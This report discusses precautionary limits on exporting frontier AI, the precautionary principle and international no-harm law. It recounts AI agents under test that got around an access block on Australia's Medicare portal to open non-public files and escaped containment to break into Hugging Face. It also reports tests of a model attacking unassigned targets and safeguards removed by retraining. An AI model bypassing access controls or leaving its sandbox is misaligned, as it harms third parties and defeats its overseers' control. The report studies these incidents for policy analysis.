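# Precautionary restrictions on exporting or deploying frontier AI across borders

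## How does frontier AI cross borders, and what harm can it do there?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents built on them. An agent is a program in which the model can take actions as well as give answers, for example by searching the web, running code or filling in forms. A handful of companies develop these models, most of them in the United States and China, but people in nearly every country use them or are affected by them. A government can let companies on its territory send these systems abroad, attach conditions or forbid the transfer. A restriction is precautionary when the government imposes it because of a harm whose likelihood or size nobody has been able to establish.

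The government that decides and the people at risk often belong to different countries. In this report, the home state is the one with jurisdiction over the developer or over the computers on which a model runs. The receiving state is where someone takes delivery of the model, hosts it or uses it. A third state is neither of these but may still suffer harm. The home state's main legal instrument is export control, a law that forbids the transfer of listed goods, software or technology to foreign places or persons, or requires a licence for it. Export control developed around shipments from one party to another, and only some of the ways in which AI crosses borders resemble that.

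### Four ways across a border

A model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Whoever holds the weights can run the model on their own computers and alter it, for instance by training it not to refuse dangerous requests. A developer may deliver weights under contract to a data centre abroad, or publish them for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. A thief who copies the weights can also run and alter the model. Publication is the hardest of these to reverse, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

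Downloadable model weights can lead to harm in almost any country. The receiving state is exposed when a local firm uses them to build a harmful product. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026), a study of liability for AI harm across borders, gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an open model from an American developer, such as one of Meta's Llama models. If the chatbot gives wrong health advice, the local courts have jurisdiction over the local company, but it is unsettled whether the American developer is liable to anyone. Third states and the developer's home state are exposed when someone uses a downloaded model to commit crimes, because a copy works equally well against targets in any country.

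Users of a closed model have remote access to it but never hold the weights. They send requests over a network to computers that the developer or its partners control, and the answers come back the same way. The developer can therefore log what people ask, refuse some requests and close accounts. The home state can also order the service shut to foreigners, as the US government did for 18 days in June 2026 with two models made by the American company Anthropic. The harm from remote access may be small and personal. Tran recounts the case of an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, after the chatbot falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal; the claim never went ahead. The harm may also be large, if a user gets help with an attack on a third state or on the home state itself. Even without misuse, the receiving state runs the risk that its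 firms and hospitals come to depend on a service that another government can switch off.

A company can sell chips, or rent out computing power in a data centre, without any finished model crossing the border. The buyer can then train or run its own models. The harm depends on what the buyer does next, perhaps years later, so it is harder to forecast than the harm from a finished model. Home states that restrict chips tend to be worried about a rival's army or intelligence service. Third states that neighbour the rival may have at least as much to fear, and the rival's own citizens may suffer if their government uses the computing power to watch them.

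The remaining way does not require anyone in the second country to buy, download or log in to anything. An agent running on computers in one country can send requests to computers in another, as any web browser does, and can read, change or damage what it finds there. For that agent the second country is a third state, even if its citizens are customers of the same developer. A rule about which foreigners may use a model does not cover this case, because the developer itself may be running the agent. This happened to Australia in June 2026.

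### The Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's universal health insurance programme. Services Australia, a government agency, runs a Medicare website that gives researchers aggregated statistics. On 18 June 2026 US time (early on 19 June in Australia), an agent that OpenAI was running in an internal evaluation visited the site to research public medical spending. When the site blocked its access to certain information, the agent got around the block and opened non-public files. The government announced the incident in September, and Information Age reported it in *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI said that the agent had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. The model was unreleased and lacked the safeguards that OpenAI normally puts on its public models.

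Nobody in Australia noticed. What followed is unusually well documented because, on 23 November, a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament at a senator's request. Most of these dates come from the timeline of those messages in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, and the day counts are calculated from the dates.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the previous row |
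|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens non-public files | – |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | at most 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | at least 29 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness, informs the national signals intelligence agency and takes the portal offline | 5 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 4 |
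| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 5 |

For at least four weeks, a foreign company knew that its software had broken into a government website, but the government did not know. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The notice arrived at 2.42 in the morning in an inbox meant for security tips from the public, and nobody opened it for almost 36 hours. Albanese called both the delay and the way OpenAI gave notice unacceptable.

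The Australian government was not quick either, and the Prime Minister's office did not hear of it until nine days after the email. In the meantime, a ministerial staffer asked whether OpenAI would go public, and the security chief of Services Australia said he would seek an agreement that the company publish nothing without mutual consent. That is an ordinary precaution while technicians fix a vulnerability, but it meant that for a few days the agency, too, was trying to control when Australians found out.

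On 28 September OpenAI published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), in which it acknowledged that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology in person on 6 October before a parliamentary inquiry into AI in Sydney. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), in The Straits Times, reports his saying that the company had learned it was better to inform people even with partial information. He also agreed with a suggestion that the break-in "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Australia depended on a company in another country to find out about the intrusion.

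Services Australia rated the impact "low", and Albanese later called the direct implications minor. That seems right for the data in question, but the account of the agents' other activity got worse over time. In September the Deputy Prime Minister, Richard Marles, described their contact with three other websites as entirely normal and said it involved only public information. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed access to data on at least five federal and state government websites, some of it non-public. According to the November timeline, just before the agent turned to Medicare, it had tried and failed to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, one of the three websites whose contact with the agents Marles had called normal.

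Kwon told the committee that OpenAI has since started monitoring models in real time during training tests, with an alarm for unintended internet use. He said this had let the company warn the government of New South Wales about a further incident within 48 hours. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports his statement and one from Anthropic's head of safeguards, who said that a review of hundreds of millions of transcripts had found no similar Australian case. Both are the companies' own accounts.

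### What the Australian inquiries concluded

A parliamentary committee and a group of government agencies both looked into the matter. The committee wrote to Albanese on 12 October with early advice to place independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, and to require companies that train new models in Australia to give the security agencies early access to those models. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) summarises the letter.

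The agencies finished their "rapid review" in November. On the 10th Albanese accepted all 18 of its recommendations and announced a regulator with the power to fine, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*. One recommendation is to explore a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that did not take reasonable steps to prevent harm its model caused. The government did not publish the review, so outsiders know the recommendations but very little of what the agencies found. The reason was apparently national security, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

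Albanese spoke of mandatory reporting as settled, but the recommendation asks the government to "consider" it, according to the wording reproduced in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The bill is not due in parliament until 2027. Until a law passes, a company that finds its agent in an Australian system may choose whether to tell anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged this to the committee and said they would welcome a duty to report, according to a Reuters story that The Standard ran as *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

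It is unclear whether the break-in was a crime under existing Australian law. Albanese did not answer directly when journalists asked. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the federal police told the inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The article appears to be a repost of another outlet's story, so it deserves some caution.

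The committee's final report followed, with 46 recommendations. Unlike the early advice, it addresses the fact that most frontier training happens outside Australia. According to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the committee wants evaluators to have "employee-like access" to a developer's systems, and suggests that developers who train offshore could meet the same requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. That would require cooperation from the developer's home country, the company, or both, because Australia can make rules for firms that do business there but has no obvious way to inspect a test run in California.

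### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI discovered the Medicare incident because of a larger one. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that the company was testing for hacking ability left their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish and download AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents had probably carried it out until four days later, according to its August 2026 "OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report". METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation the same month and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

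Hugging Face is an American company, so on paper one American firm's software broke into another's. But developers around the world download models from the platform, and if the agents had corrupted files there, those downloads could have spread the damage to countries with no connection to the test.

The review that OpenAI began afterwards covered billions of agent runs and led it to the Medicare portal. By October the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, and it was still searching records back to November 2025. Marles has said that the Australian case was the first of its kind that any company had reported to any government. That may be right, but as long as companies decide for themselves whether to report, the number of reported cases is only a minimum and may be well below the true number. The two incidents suggest that some cases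 also go undetected, since Hugging Face noticed its intruders but Services Australia, which had an old system and less reason to look, did not.

### From known harms to unknown probabilities

These break-ins, like the false story about the mayor, are known harms. They have dates and victims, and someone can in principle add up the damage. Tran observes that insurers have begun to pilot policies against losses from chatbot errors, a fair sign that the risk has become ordinary enough to price. Nobody restricts exports of a whole technology because of harms on this scale, and the case for restriction rests on larger harms that have not happened.

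The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, runs simulated attacks on computer networks. One simulated attack has 32 steps, from first examining a company's network to controlling all of it. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result is relevant to weakly protected systems but doesn't show how a model would perform against a well-defended one, such as a bank's.

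A later test more closely resembles what happened in Australia. The institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with the company's filters against hacking requests switched off, to see whether it would attack simulated targets outside its assignment without being asked. The Next Web's "GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests" (September 2026) reports that the model completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Estimating the chance of real damage from these percentages would also require knowing how often agents run in comparable conditions and how many real targets are as weak as the simulated ones. The results do show that the Medicare agent's behaviour was not a freak event, and that the more capable model did more of it in this test.

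Such estimates are hard to make in biology, even with a good experiment. Some people worry that a model could coach an untrained person through the laboratory work needed to make a dangerous virus. Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They gave 153 novices harmless laboratory tasks that together resemble such work. One group could use mid-2025 AI models and the internet, while the other could use only the internet. The main outcome was completing the core sequence of tasks, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group did.

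Those percentages show no benefit from the models, but they represent only about four people against five. With so few successes, the trial cannot distinguish a useless assistant from a moderately useful one. When the researchers pooled the separate tasks, they estimated that AI help multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (it hinders) to 2.62 (it more than doubles the chance). The models were also more than a year old by the autumn of 2026, and no laboratory trial with that year's models had come to light by October. The trial is therefore decent evidence that chatbots had not yet given amateurs the abilities of virologists in 2025, but it provides almost no evidence about how much a current model would help a trained biologist.

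For other risks, no measurement yields a probability that experts would agree on. The clearest example is loss of control, in which no one can correct or stop AI systems any longer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, records views on its likelihood that range from implausible to likely, and gives no joint estimate. Some experts with views in between argue that even a modest chance deserves attention because the outcome would be so severe. Tran applies the economists' term Knightian uncertainty to this condition, in which people do not know the odds and cannot fully list the possible outcomes. No single state could regulate or repair such a harm, so everyone is exposed, including the home state.

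As evidence comes in, it becomes possible to estimate some risks that previously had no agreed probability. A few years ago, people could only speculate about an AI agent breaking into a foreign government's website, and now one such break-in has been documented down to the minute. But not every risk will be clarified by an incident like the Medicare case, because for some of the worst outcomes the decisive evidence would be the outcome itself.

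### Whom a restriction protects

A restriction is self-protecting when it aims to prevent harm to the state that imposes it, as when a government withholds chips to keep a rival's armed forces from catching up with its own, and other-protecting when it aims to prevent harm to people in other countries. A rule against releasing a model that could disable hospitals in any country would be both.

A restriction's announced purpose is weak evidence of which kind it is, because a government may present the protection of its own lead as a service to the world. A better test is to ask who would be worse off if the restriction were lifted and the feared harm came about. Suppose Washington had required developers in early 2026 to keep unreleased agents off the open internet during tests. That rule would have made the Medicare portal safer, which protects Australians, and Hugging Face safer, which primarily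 protects an American company. It would have served both purposes, so even a government that cared only about its own firms might have adopted it. If Washington had instead barred Australians from using OpenAI's products, the agent would still have reached the portal.

Restrictions that protect the home state are easy to explain to its own voters, though foreigners who lose access may object. Restrictions meant to protect people abroad raise a further problem, because they may deny the technology to the same people they are meant to protect, who may weigh protection against access differently than the home state does. Australia, for example, wants protection from agents that foreign companies run. But its parliamentary committee also received evidence that foreign export controls and suppliers' decisions can affect the country's access to advanced models and hardware, even when the supplier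 is a close ally, and it recommended building more AI capability at home.

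## What does precaution ask for when the probability of harm is unknown?

People usually weigh a risk by multiplying the size of the harm by its probability. That works for car accidents and perhaps for chatbot errors, but experts don't agree on a probability for loss of control over AI. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sets out the terms decision theorists use for these different situations. People decide under risk when they know the possible outcomes and can put probabilities on them. They decide under uncertainty when they know the outcomes but lack precise probabilities, and under ignorance when they cannot list all the outcomes.

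The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt at a rule for making decisions when probabilities are unknown. It grew out of environmental policy, partly in response to cases such as asbestos, where regulators waited for proof of a link with lung disease and got it too late to prevent severe damage. Its supporters agree that governments should sometimes act before harm is proven, but disagree about when to act and who has to prove what.

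### Three versions of the principle

The most quoted wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. Under Principle 15, states are to apply a precautionary approach widely, "according to their capabilities", to protect the environment. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty shall ..." cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation.

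Suppose a developer wants to publish a model's weights, and biologists disagree about whether the model would help someone make a dangerous virus. Under the Rio wording, officials may not use that uncertainty as a reason to do nothing. They may still allow publication for another reason, for example because every effective measure would cost too much.

On another reading, uncertainty justifies action. Officials may order a developer to hold back a model's weights because of a plausible concern, and the developer cannot defeat the order just because nobody has proved the harm. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, call this a weak interpretation because it permits restrictions without requiring them. Some judges and scholars say the precautionary principle requires action, though its status in international law is disputed.

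The most demanding version of precaution requires whoever proposes an activity to prove that it is safe. In 1982 the UN General Assembly adopted the World Charter for Nature, under which activities should not go ahead until people fully understand their potential adverse effects. In 1998 a group of scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists met at Wingspread in Wisconsin and put the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity. Under such a rule, a developer could not publish a model's weights until it had shown that publication was safe. Drug regulators already work roughly this way. A trial can cover a drug's intended use because the drug has a dose and a disease to treat, but nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model.

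The Wingspread statement also calls for an open and democratic process that includes potentially affected parties and considers the option of doing nothing. When AI crosses borders, many of those parties live in other countries and have no vote in the home state. This requirement concerns who takes part in the decision, and it is hard to place on a scale from weak to strong precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009), which compares precautionary practices in navigation, rejects such scales altogether, treating the practices as too diverse to rank. The three versions are still useful for working out what a government must show before it restricts something.

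### The European Commission's tests

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) gave officials instructions for applying the principle, partly to stop governments from using it as disguised protectionism. Officials must first identify a potentially dangerous effect and evaluate the science as completely as they can. They may invoke the principle only if that evaluation can't establish the risk with enough certainty.

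Whether to act is then a political decision, and officials may choose to fund research or do nothing. They may also go as far as stopping a product's distribution or ordering its withdrawal from the market, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*. If they act, the measure has to meet six tests. The right-hand column below applies these tests to AI, although the Commission did not have AI in mind.

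| Test | What the Commission requires | Question for a restriction on AI exports |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | The measure fits the chosen level of protection; a total ban is sometimes the only adequate response, but not always | Would a delay or closer monitoring protect people as well as a ban? |
| Non-discrimination | Officials treat comparable situations alike unless they have objective grounds for a difference | Is the model more dangerous in foreign hands than in domestic ones? |
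| Consistency | The measure resembles those already taken in similar areas | Does the government also restrict equally capable models from other developers? |
| Costs and benefits | Officials compare action with inaction, in the short and long term, including non-economic effects | What do people abroad lose without the model? |
| Review | The measure lasts while the science is incomplete and the risk is too high for society to accept, and officials re-examine it periodically | Which finding would end the restriction? |
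| Burden of proof | Officials may make the producer supply the missing evidence, but not as a general rule | Who runs the safety tests, and who pays for them? |

The non-discrimination test is hard for export restrictions to meet because they treat foreigners differently by design. If a government fears that criminals will use a model to attack hospitals, criminals at home are as much of a problem as those abroad. The government might reply that its police can arrest the ones at home, which could count as an objective ground for the difference in treatment. A restriction meant to keep a model from a rival's armed forces has an obvious ground for treating that rival differently, but it protects the home state, and officials should defend it on that basis.

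In its cost-benefit test, the Commission told officials to compare the overall costs of action and inaction to the European Community. For a product sold within Europe, this covers most of the people the product might help or hurt. But if a state applied the test to exports and counted only its own residents, it could leave out both the foreigners a model might harm and those who would lose access to it.

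### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argued that the strong versions of the principle give no guidance. They forbid any step that might cause serious harm until someone has shown it to be safe. But regulation can also cause harm. A regulator who demands longer drug trials protects some patients from side effects but leaves others without treatment in the meantime. Doing nothing can be dangerous too, so the principle, applied consistently, forbids the activity, regulating it and leaving it alone.

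The same can happen with AI exports. Suppose a government withholds a model that is good at finding flaws in software. Attackers abroad cannot use it, but neither can the technicians who protect foreign hospitals. Nobody can prove that releasing the model is safe or that withholding it is. In the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, a shorter version of the argument, Sunstein adds that the strong precautionary principle is not limited to serious or irreversible threats, which makes the problem worse because almost every policy carries some lesser risk.

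Sunstein suggests that many people find the strong principle helpful, even though it forbids everything, because they look at only some of the risks. People dislike losses more than they value equal gains, and they notice dangers that come easily to mind. They may also neglect how improbable an outcome is, assume that nature is benign and overlook the wider effects of regulation. In the case of AI, the Medicare break-in is easier to picture than a patient whose clinic never got a useful model. But a kind of catastrophe that has never happened is also hard to picture, so the same bias can lead people to overlook it. These biases give officials a reason to check their list of risks, but don't show that any particular fear is exaggerated.

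Sunstein does not object to all precaution. He compares it with insurance and accepts that it can be worth spending money to prevent even an unlikely disaster. Druzin and colleagues point out that he supports an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear* for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. In those cases he favours a large margin of safety, achieved by the least costly means.

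Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* presents the critics' case as a dilemma. If the principle means only that uncertainty does not excuse inaction, it is true but trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. If it requires precaution against every plausible and serious hazard, it contradicts itself in the way Sunstein describes.

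The weak version may be less trivial than this suggests. The law professor John McGinnis has argued that governments should postpone any regulation aimed at existential risk from AI until regulators know more. That comes close to the excuse that the Rio wording disallows. He also argues that regulation would sacrifice large benefits, and the weak version does not address that argument.

### Gardiner's conditions and Steel's consistency requirement

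One way to decide without probabilities is the maximin rule, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It is far too cautious as a general rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two options, one that yields 7 or 6 and another that yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed to use maximin only under four conditions, which he drew from the political philosopher John Rawls:

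1. The decision-makers have no probabilities, or only very insecure ones.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
4. The threats are realistic, so far-fetched possibilities do not count.

Buying insurance fits these conditions well, which Steel sees as a problem. In his summary of Gardiner, the precaution must guarantee that catastrophe will be avoided, at minimal cost. Nearly every decision rule recommends precaution in such an easy case, so that agreement does not help officials when a precaution is expensive or might fail. Gardiner avoids Sunstein's contradiction, but arguably makes the principle trivial.

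Restrictions on AI exports often fail these conditions. A receiving state with too few doctors may care a great deal about the gains from a medical model. A home state can seldom guarantee that its restriction will avert a catastrophe, because a developer in another country may release something similar a few months later. Such a guarantee is more realistic when the danger comes only from the home state's own developers, for example from an unreleased agent they are testing. Keeping that agent off the open internet deprives foreigners of almost nothing, so this is one of the few cases where Gardiner's rule clearly applies.

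Philosophers also disagree about why the worst case deserves special attention. People might dislike unknown odds (ambiguity aversion), or they might give bad outcomes extra weight even when they know the odds. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends extra weight for bad outcomes as the better basis for the precautionary principle. If that is right, better estimates of the odds would not by themselves end the case for precaution. A government that learned that the chance of catastrophe was exactly 1% could still reasonably sacrifice more than the expected loss to avoid it.

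Steel begins his reply to the dilemma with two others that he finds inadequate. Some defenders set a minimum standard of evidence that a threat must meet before the principle applies. This excludes the most far-fetched threats, but the harm from a restriction may meet the same standard, and then the contradiction returns. Others apply the principle only to the danger under discussion. On this view, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics as a precaution would consider the risk of infection but ignore the spread of resistant bacteria. Steel objects that there is no good reason to ignore a plausible and serious side effect.

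He sees more promise in proportionality, the idea that a precaution should match the risk, but thinks its defenders have left it too vague. He makes it precise by adding a consistency requirement, which says that the version of the precautionary principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. The same standard of evidence and threshold of harm must apply to both the activity and the precaution.

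Suppose a government's rule is to prevent anything that could, by some scientifically plausible mechanism, kill thousands of people. Experts describe such a mechanism for a new model, and officials consider permanently banning its export. Then they learn that hospitals abroad depend on the model to detect attacks on their networks, and that cutting them off could plausibly kill thousands too. The rule now prohibits both the export and the ban. It might allow a three-month delay that exempts the hospitals' security teams, if nobody can describe a comparable mechanism by which the delay would kill thousands. If the rule prohibits every option, officials can require stronger evidence than a plausible mechanism, but they must then apply that standard to the harms of restricting exports as well as the harms of allowing them.

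This requirement answers the charge of contradiction, but it doesn't determine which precaution is best, because several may meet it and some of those may be wasteful. It is useful in practice because it holds both sides to the same standard of evidence. Officials cannot accept speculation about what a model might do while demanding proof of what a restriction might do, and opponents of the restriction cannot do the reverse.

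### What is a delay worth?

Most arguments for precaution assume that people will know more later. An invented example shows how much depends on this assumption. A government is deciding whether to let a domestic developer release a model abroad. In arbitrary units, release would bring a benefit of 10, and a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000. The probability of catastrophe is either 0.01% or 2%, and the government considers the two figures equally likely. If it delays the release, it loses 1 unit but learns which figure is right. It chooses the option with the highest expected value.

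If the government releases now, the average probability is 1.005%, so the expected harm is 10.05 and release is worth 10 − 10.05 = −0.05. Never releasing is worth 0. If the government waits and learns that the probability is 0.01%, it releases and gets 10 − 0.1 − 1 = 8.9. If it learns that the probability is 2%, releasing would be worth 10 − 20 − 1 = −11, so it doesn't release and gets 0. Waiting is therefore worth the average of 8.9 and 0, which is 4.45, making it by far the best choice.

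Waiting is worth 4.45 if the 1 represents benefit lost through delay, because the government loses that benefit only if it eventually releases the model. If the 1 is instead the price of testing, the government pays it either way and waiting is worth 3.95, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

If nine-tenths of the harm would fall on other countries and the home state ignores that part, it counts the catastrophe as a loss of only 100. Releasing now is worth 10 − 1.005, or about 9.0. If it waits, it gets 8.99 after the good news and 10 − 2 − 1 = 7 after the bad news, an average of about 8.0. It would release the model whatever it learned, so the information is useless to it and waiting only lowers its payoff by 1.

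| Option | Home state counts all the harm | Home state counts a tenth of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | −0.05 | 9.0 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, then decide | 4.45 | 8.0 |

Even a government that counts half of the worldwide harm would release too early here. If it counts a share *s* of the harm, releasing now is worth 10 − 10.05*s*. Waiting is worth 4.5 − 0.05*s* if *s* is above 0.45, because the government would then cancel the release after bad news. The two values are equal when *s* is 0.55.

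The example assumes that the home state counts the whole benefit, perhaps because its own company earns the money. If it counted only a tenth of the benefit, a tenth of the loss from delay and a tenth of the harm, every number in the first column would shrink by the same factor and waiting would still be the better choice. The bias therefore arises because the home state keeps the gains while most of the harm falls elsewhere, not simply because it ignores foreigners.

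Several changes reverse the case for waiting, even for a government that counts all the harm:

- Delay may teach nothing. The average probability is then still 1.005% afterwards, and a late release is worth −1.05. The government would not release, so waiting is worth no more than never releasing. The choice between releasing now and never releasing is nearly a toss-up: if release were worth 10.1, releasing now would be best.
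- The lower figure may be much more likely. Once the chance that 2% is correct falls below one in eleven, about 9%, releasing now beats waiting.
- Another country may release an equally dangerous model anyway. If the home state's release then adds no further harm, it is worth 10 now and 9 after the delay.

Partial information still helps. If the tests identify the right figure three times out of four, waiting is worth about 1.96. The example also assumes that release is irreversible, as it is for published weights. With remote access, the government could let people use the model and shut it off if evidence of danger emerged, although that helps only if the evidence comes before the catastrophe.

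The example treats the two figures as equally likely, but governments often lack such probabilities. Minimax regret, a rule described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, does not need them. Under this rule, a government chooses the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best result it could have had. If 0.01% is right, releasing now would have been best, at 9.9; if 2% is right, not releasing would have been best. A government that releases now could therefore fall short by as much as 10, and one that never releases by as much as 9.9. One that waits falls short by at most 1, so the rule strongly favours waiting.

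Strict maximin instead rules out release entirely. It compares options only by their worst possible outcomes, and a catastrophe remains possible even at a probability of 0.01%. Philosophers have defended both rules as the right reading of precaution. The choice between them depends partly on Gardiner's second condition, whether the gains from release matter much to those who would receive them.

### Does precaution suit AI?

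Druzin and colleagues argue that governments must act on the possibility that AI will cause human extinction, though they accept that scientists disagree about whether the threat is real. In their view, the alarm among leading AI experts is enough to count as a threat of serious or irreversible damage. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. They also note that small island states called for precaution in the climate negotiations of the early 1990s, when the evidence was weaker, because they feared that proof would come too late to save them.

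The comparison with climate change supports acting before the proof is complete, but climate scientists already had a physical mechanism to study. A survey of worried experts shows that the question is open but gives officials little information about how the harm would happen. Under the Commission's standard, officials need a scientific evaluation of the danger, not just a count of opinions. The evidence is better for cyberattacks, where the UK AI Security Institute has run repeated tests, than for extinction, so precaution against cyberattacks is easier to justify.

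Druzin and colleagues would also shift the burden of proof to developers. Their reason comes from Christopher Weeramantry, a judge of the International Court of Justice, who observed in a case about nuclear tests that the party creating a danger may hold most of the information about it. This fits the Medicare case well, and it is a good reason to make developers run tests and disclose the results. But Druzin and colleagues would also keep AI products off the market until people fully understand their potential adverse effects. No current general-purpose model could meet that condition, so it amounts to a ban on all of them, and Sunstein's objection applies in full.

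Three American law professors, Arbel, Tokson and Lin, make a broader case for precaution in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that nobody can yet know the harms or benefits of AI, and that this favours regulating the technology itself, from research onwards, as well as its particular uses. They point out that models acquire abilities their designers did not plan, that their inner workings are opaque and that anyone with a copy can cheaply make more.

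Arbel and colleagues illustrate the problem with a 2023 experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Researchers asked a model from Meta how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus in order to release it, and the model refused. It answered after about $200 of further training to remove the safeguards. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that the recipe is not the hardest part of making a biological weapon, so the experiment is weak evidence about the danger of an attack, but it is much better evidence that a government should not treat a model's refusals as a safeguard once the weights are public.

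Critics of precaution start from the benefits of AI. McGinnis contrasts the certain gains from AI with existential risks on which there is no consensus. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, warned in 2019 that precaution based on exaggerated fears would limit innovation and slow adoption. In the debate over a Californian safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, the Chamber of Progress, an industry group, said that the scenario of models "spun out of control" had no basis in reality. The Hugging Face break-in has since undermined that last claim by showing that developers can lose control of what they are testing, though it does not show that extinction is likely.

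McGinnis would postpone regulation until more is known, while his opponents would postpone release for the same reason. In the invented example, a delay loses the world 1, not the whole certain benefit of 10. Waiting to regulate can be the worse mistake if a developer publishes dangerous weights in the meantime. But restrictions can also be hard to undo. Officials may be reluctant to give up a new power, and foreign customers who have moved to another supplier may not return. Critics of a restriction have a stronger case when it has no end date and produces no new information.

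The American Enterprise Institute's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) argues that regulators designed precautionary frameworks for older "big data" systems, and that these frameworks suit large language models badly. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sorts applications by anticipated risk and imposes stricter duties on the riskier ones. The think tank prefers case-by-case rules for specific applications to general rules for the technology, which is nearly the opposite of what Arbel and colleagues want.

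The American Enterprise Institute's argument is reasonable for a medical chatbot, because the dangers depend on how a clinic uses the product, and the receiving state can observe this much better than the home state can. But rules for applications do not cover a model that causes harm before it has any applications, as in the Medicare case, where Australia had no application to regulate. Published weights raise a similar problem, because people may use them in ways that no regulator has seen. In both cases, the home state has to regulate the developer or the model if it wants to act before harm occurs.

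Critics also suspect that governments use precaution as a pretext for protecting their own industries. Sunstein cites European farmers who invoked it against American competitors growing genetically modified crops. A country that exports AI may be tempted to present protecting its own lead as precaution. The Commission's non-discrimination test would expose some of these cases, since a government that fears what a model can do, whoever uses it, has reason to restrict it at home too.

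## Must a state prevent AI under its control from harming other countries?

A home state does not necessarily break the law by ignoring precaution. Its legal duties to other countries begin with the no-harm rule, which requires it to take reasonable care that activities under its jurisdiction do not cause significant harm to other states. The rule is part of customary international law, which binds states because they have long accepted it as law, even if they have signed no treaty on the subject. No international court appears to have applied the rule to AI. Judges and arbitrators developed it in disputes about air pollution, naval mines and pulp mills, and it is uncertain how much of their reasoning applies to software.

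### From a smelter to the climate

In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur dioxide from a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington state. The United States brought a claim against Canada, and in 1941 an arbitral tribunal held that Canada had to make the smelter comply with international law. The tribunal said this duty covered only injuries of serious consequence, proven by clear and convincing evidence. The fumes had already been damaging farms for years, so the tribunal did not have to decide what a state must do about harm that may never happen.

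The Corfu Channel case added a duty to warn. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and dozens of sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines. It held Albania responsible in 1949 because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. The Court said that a state is obliged "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate the rights of other states.

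In the Pulp Mills case, decided by the International Court of Justice in 2010, Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised two mills on the river between them. The court treated prevention as a duty of due diligence and held that a state must assess the environmental impact of a project that may cause significant harm across a border. It found that Uruguay had failed to notify Argentina as their treaty required, but did not find that Uruguay had unlawfully polluted the river. A state can therefore breach its duty to inform a neighbour even if nobody proves any damage.

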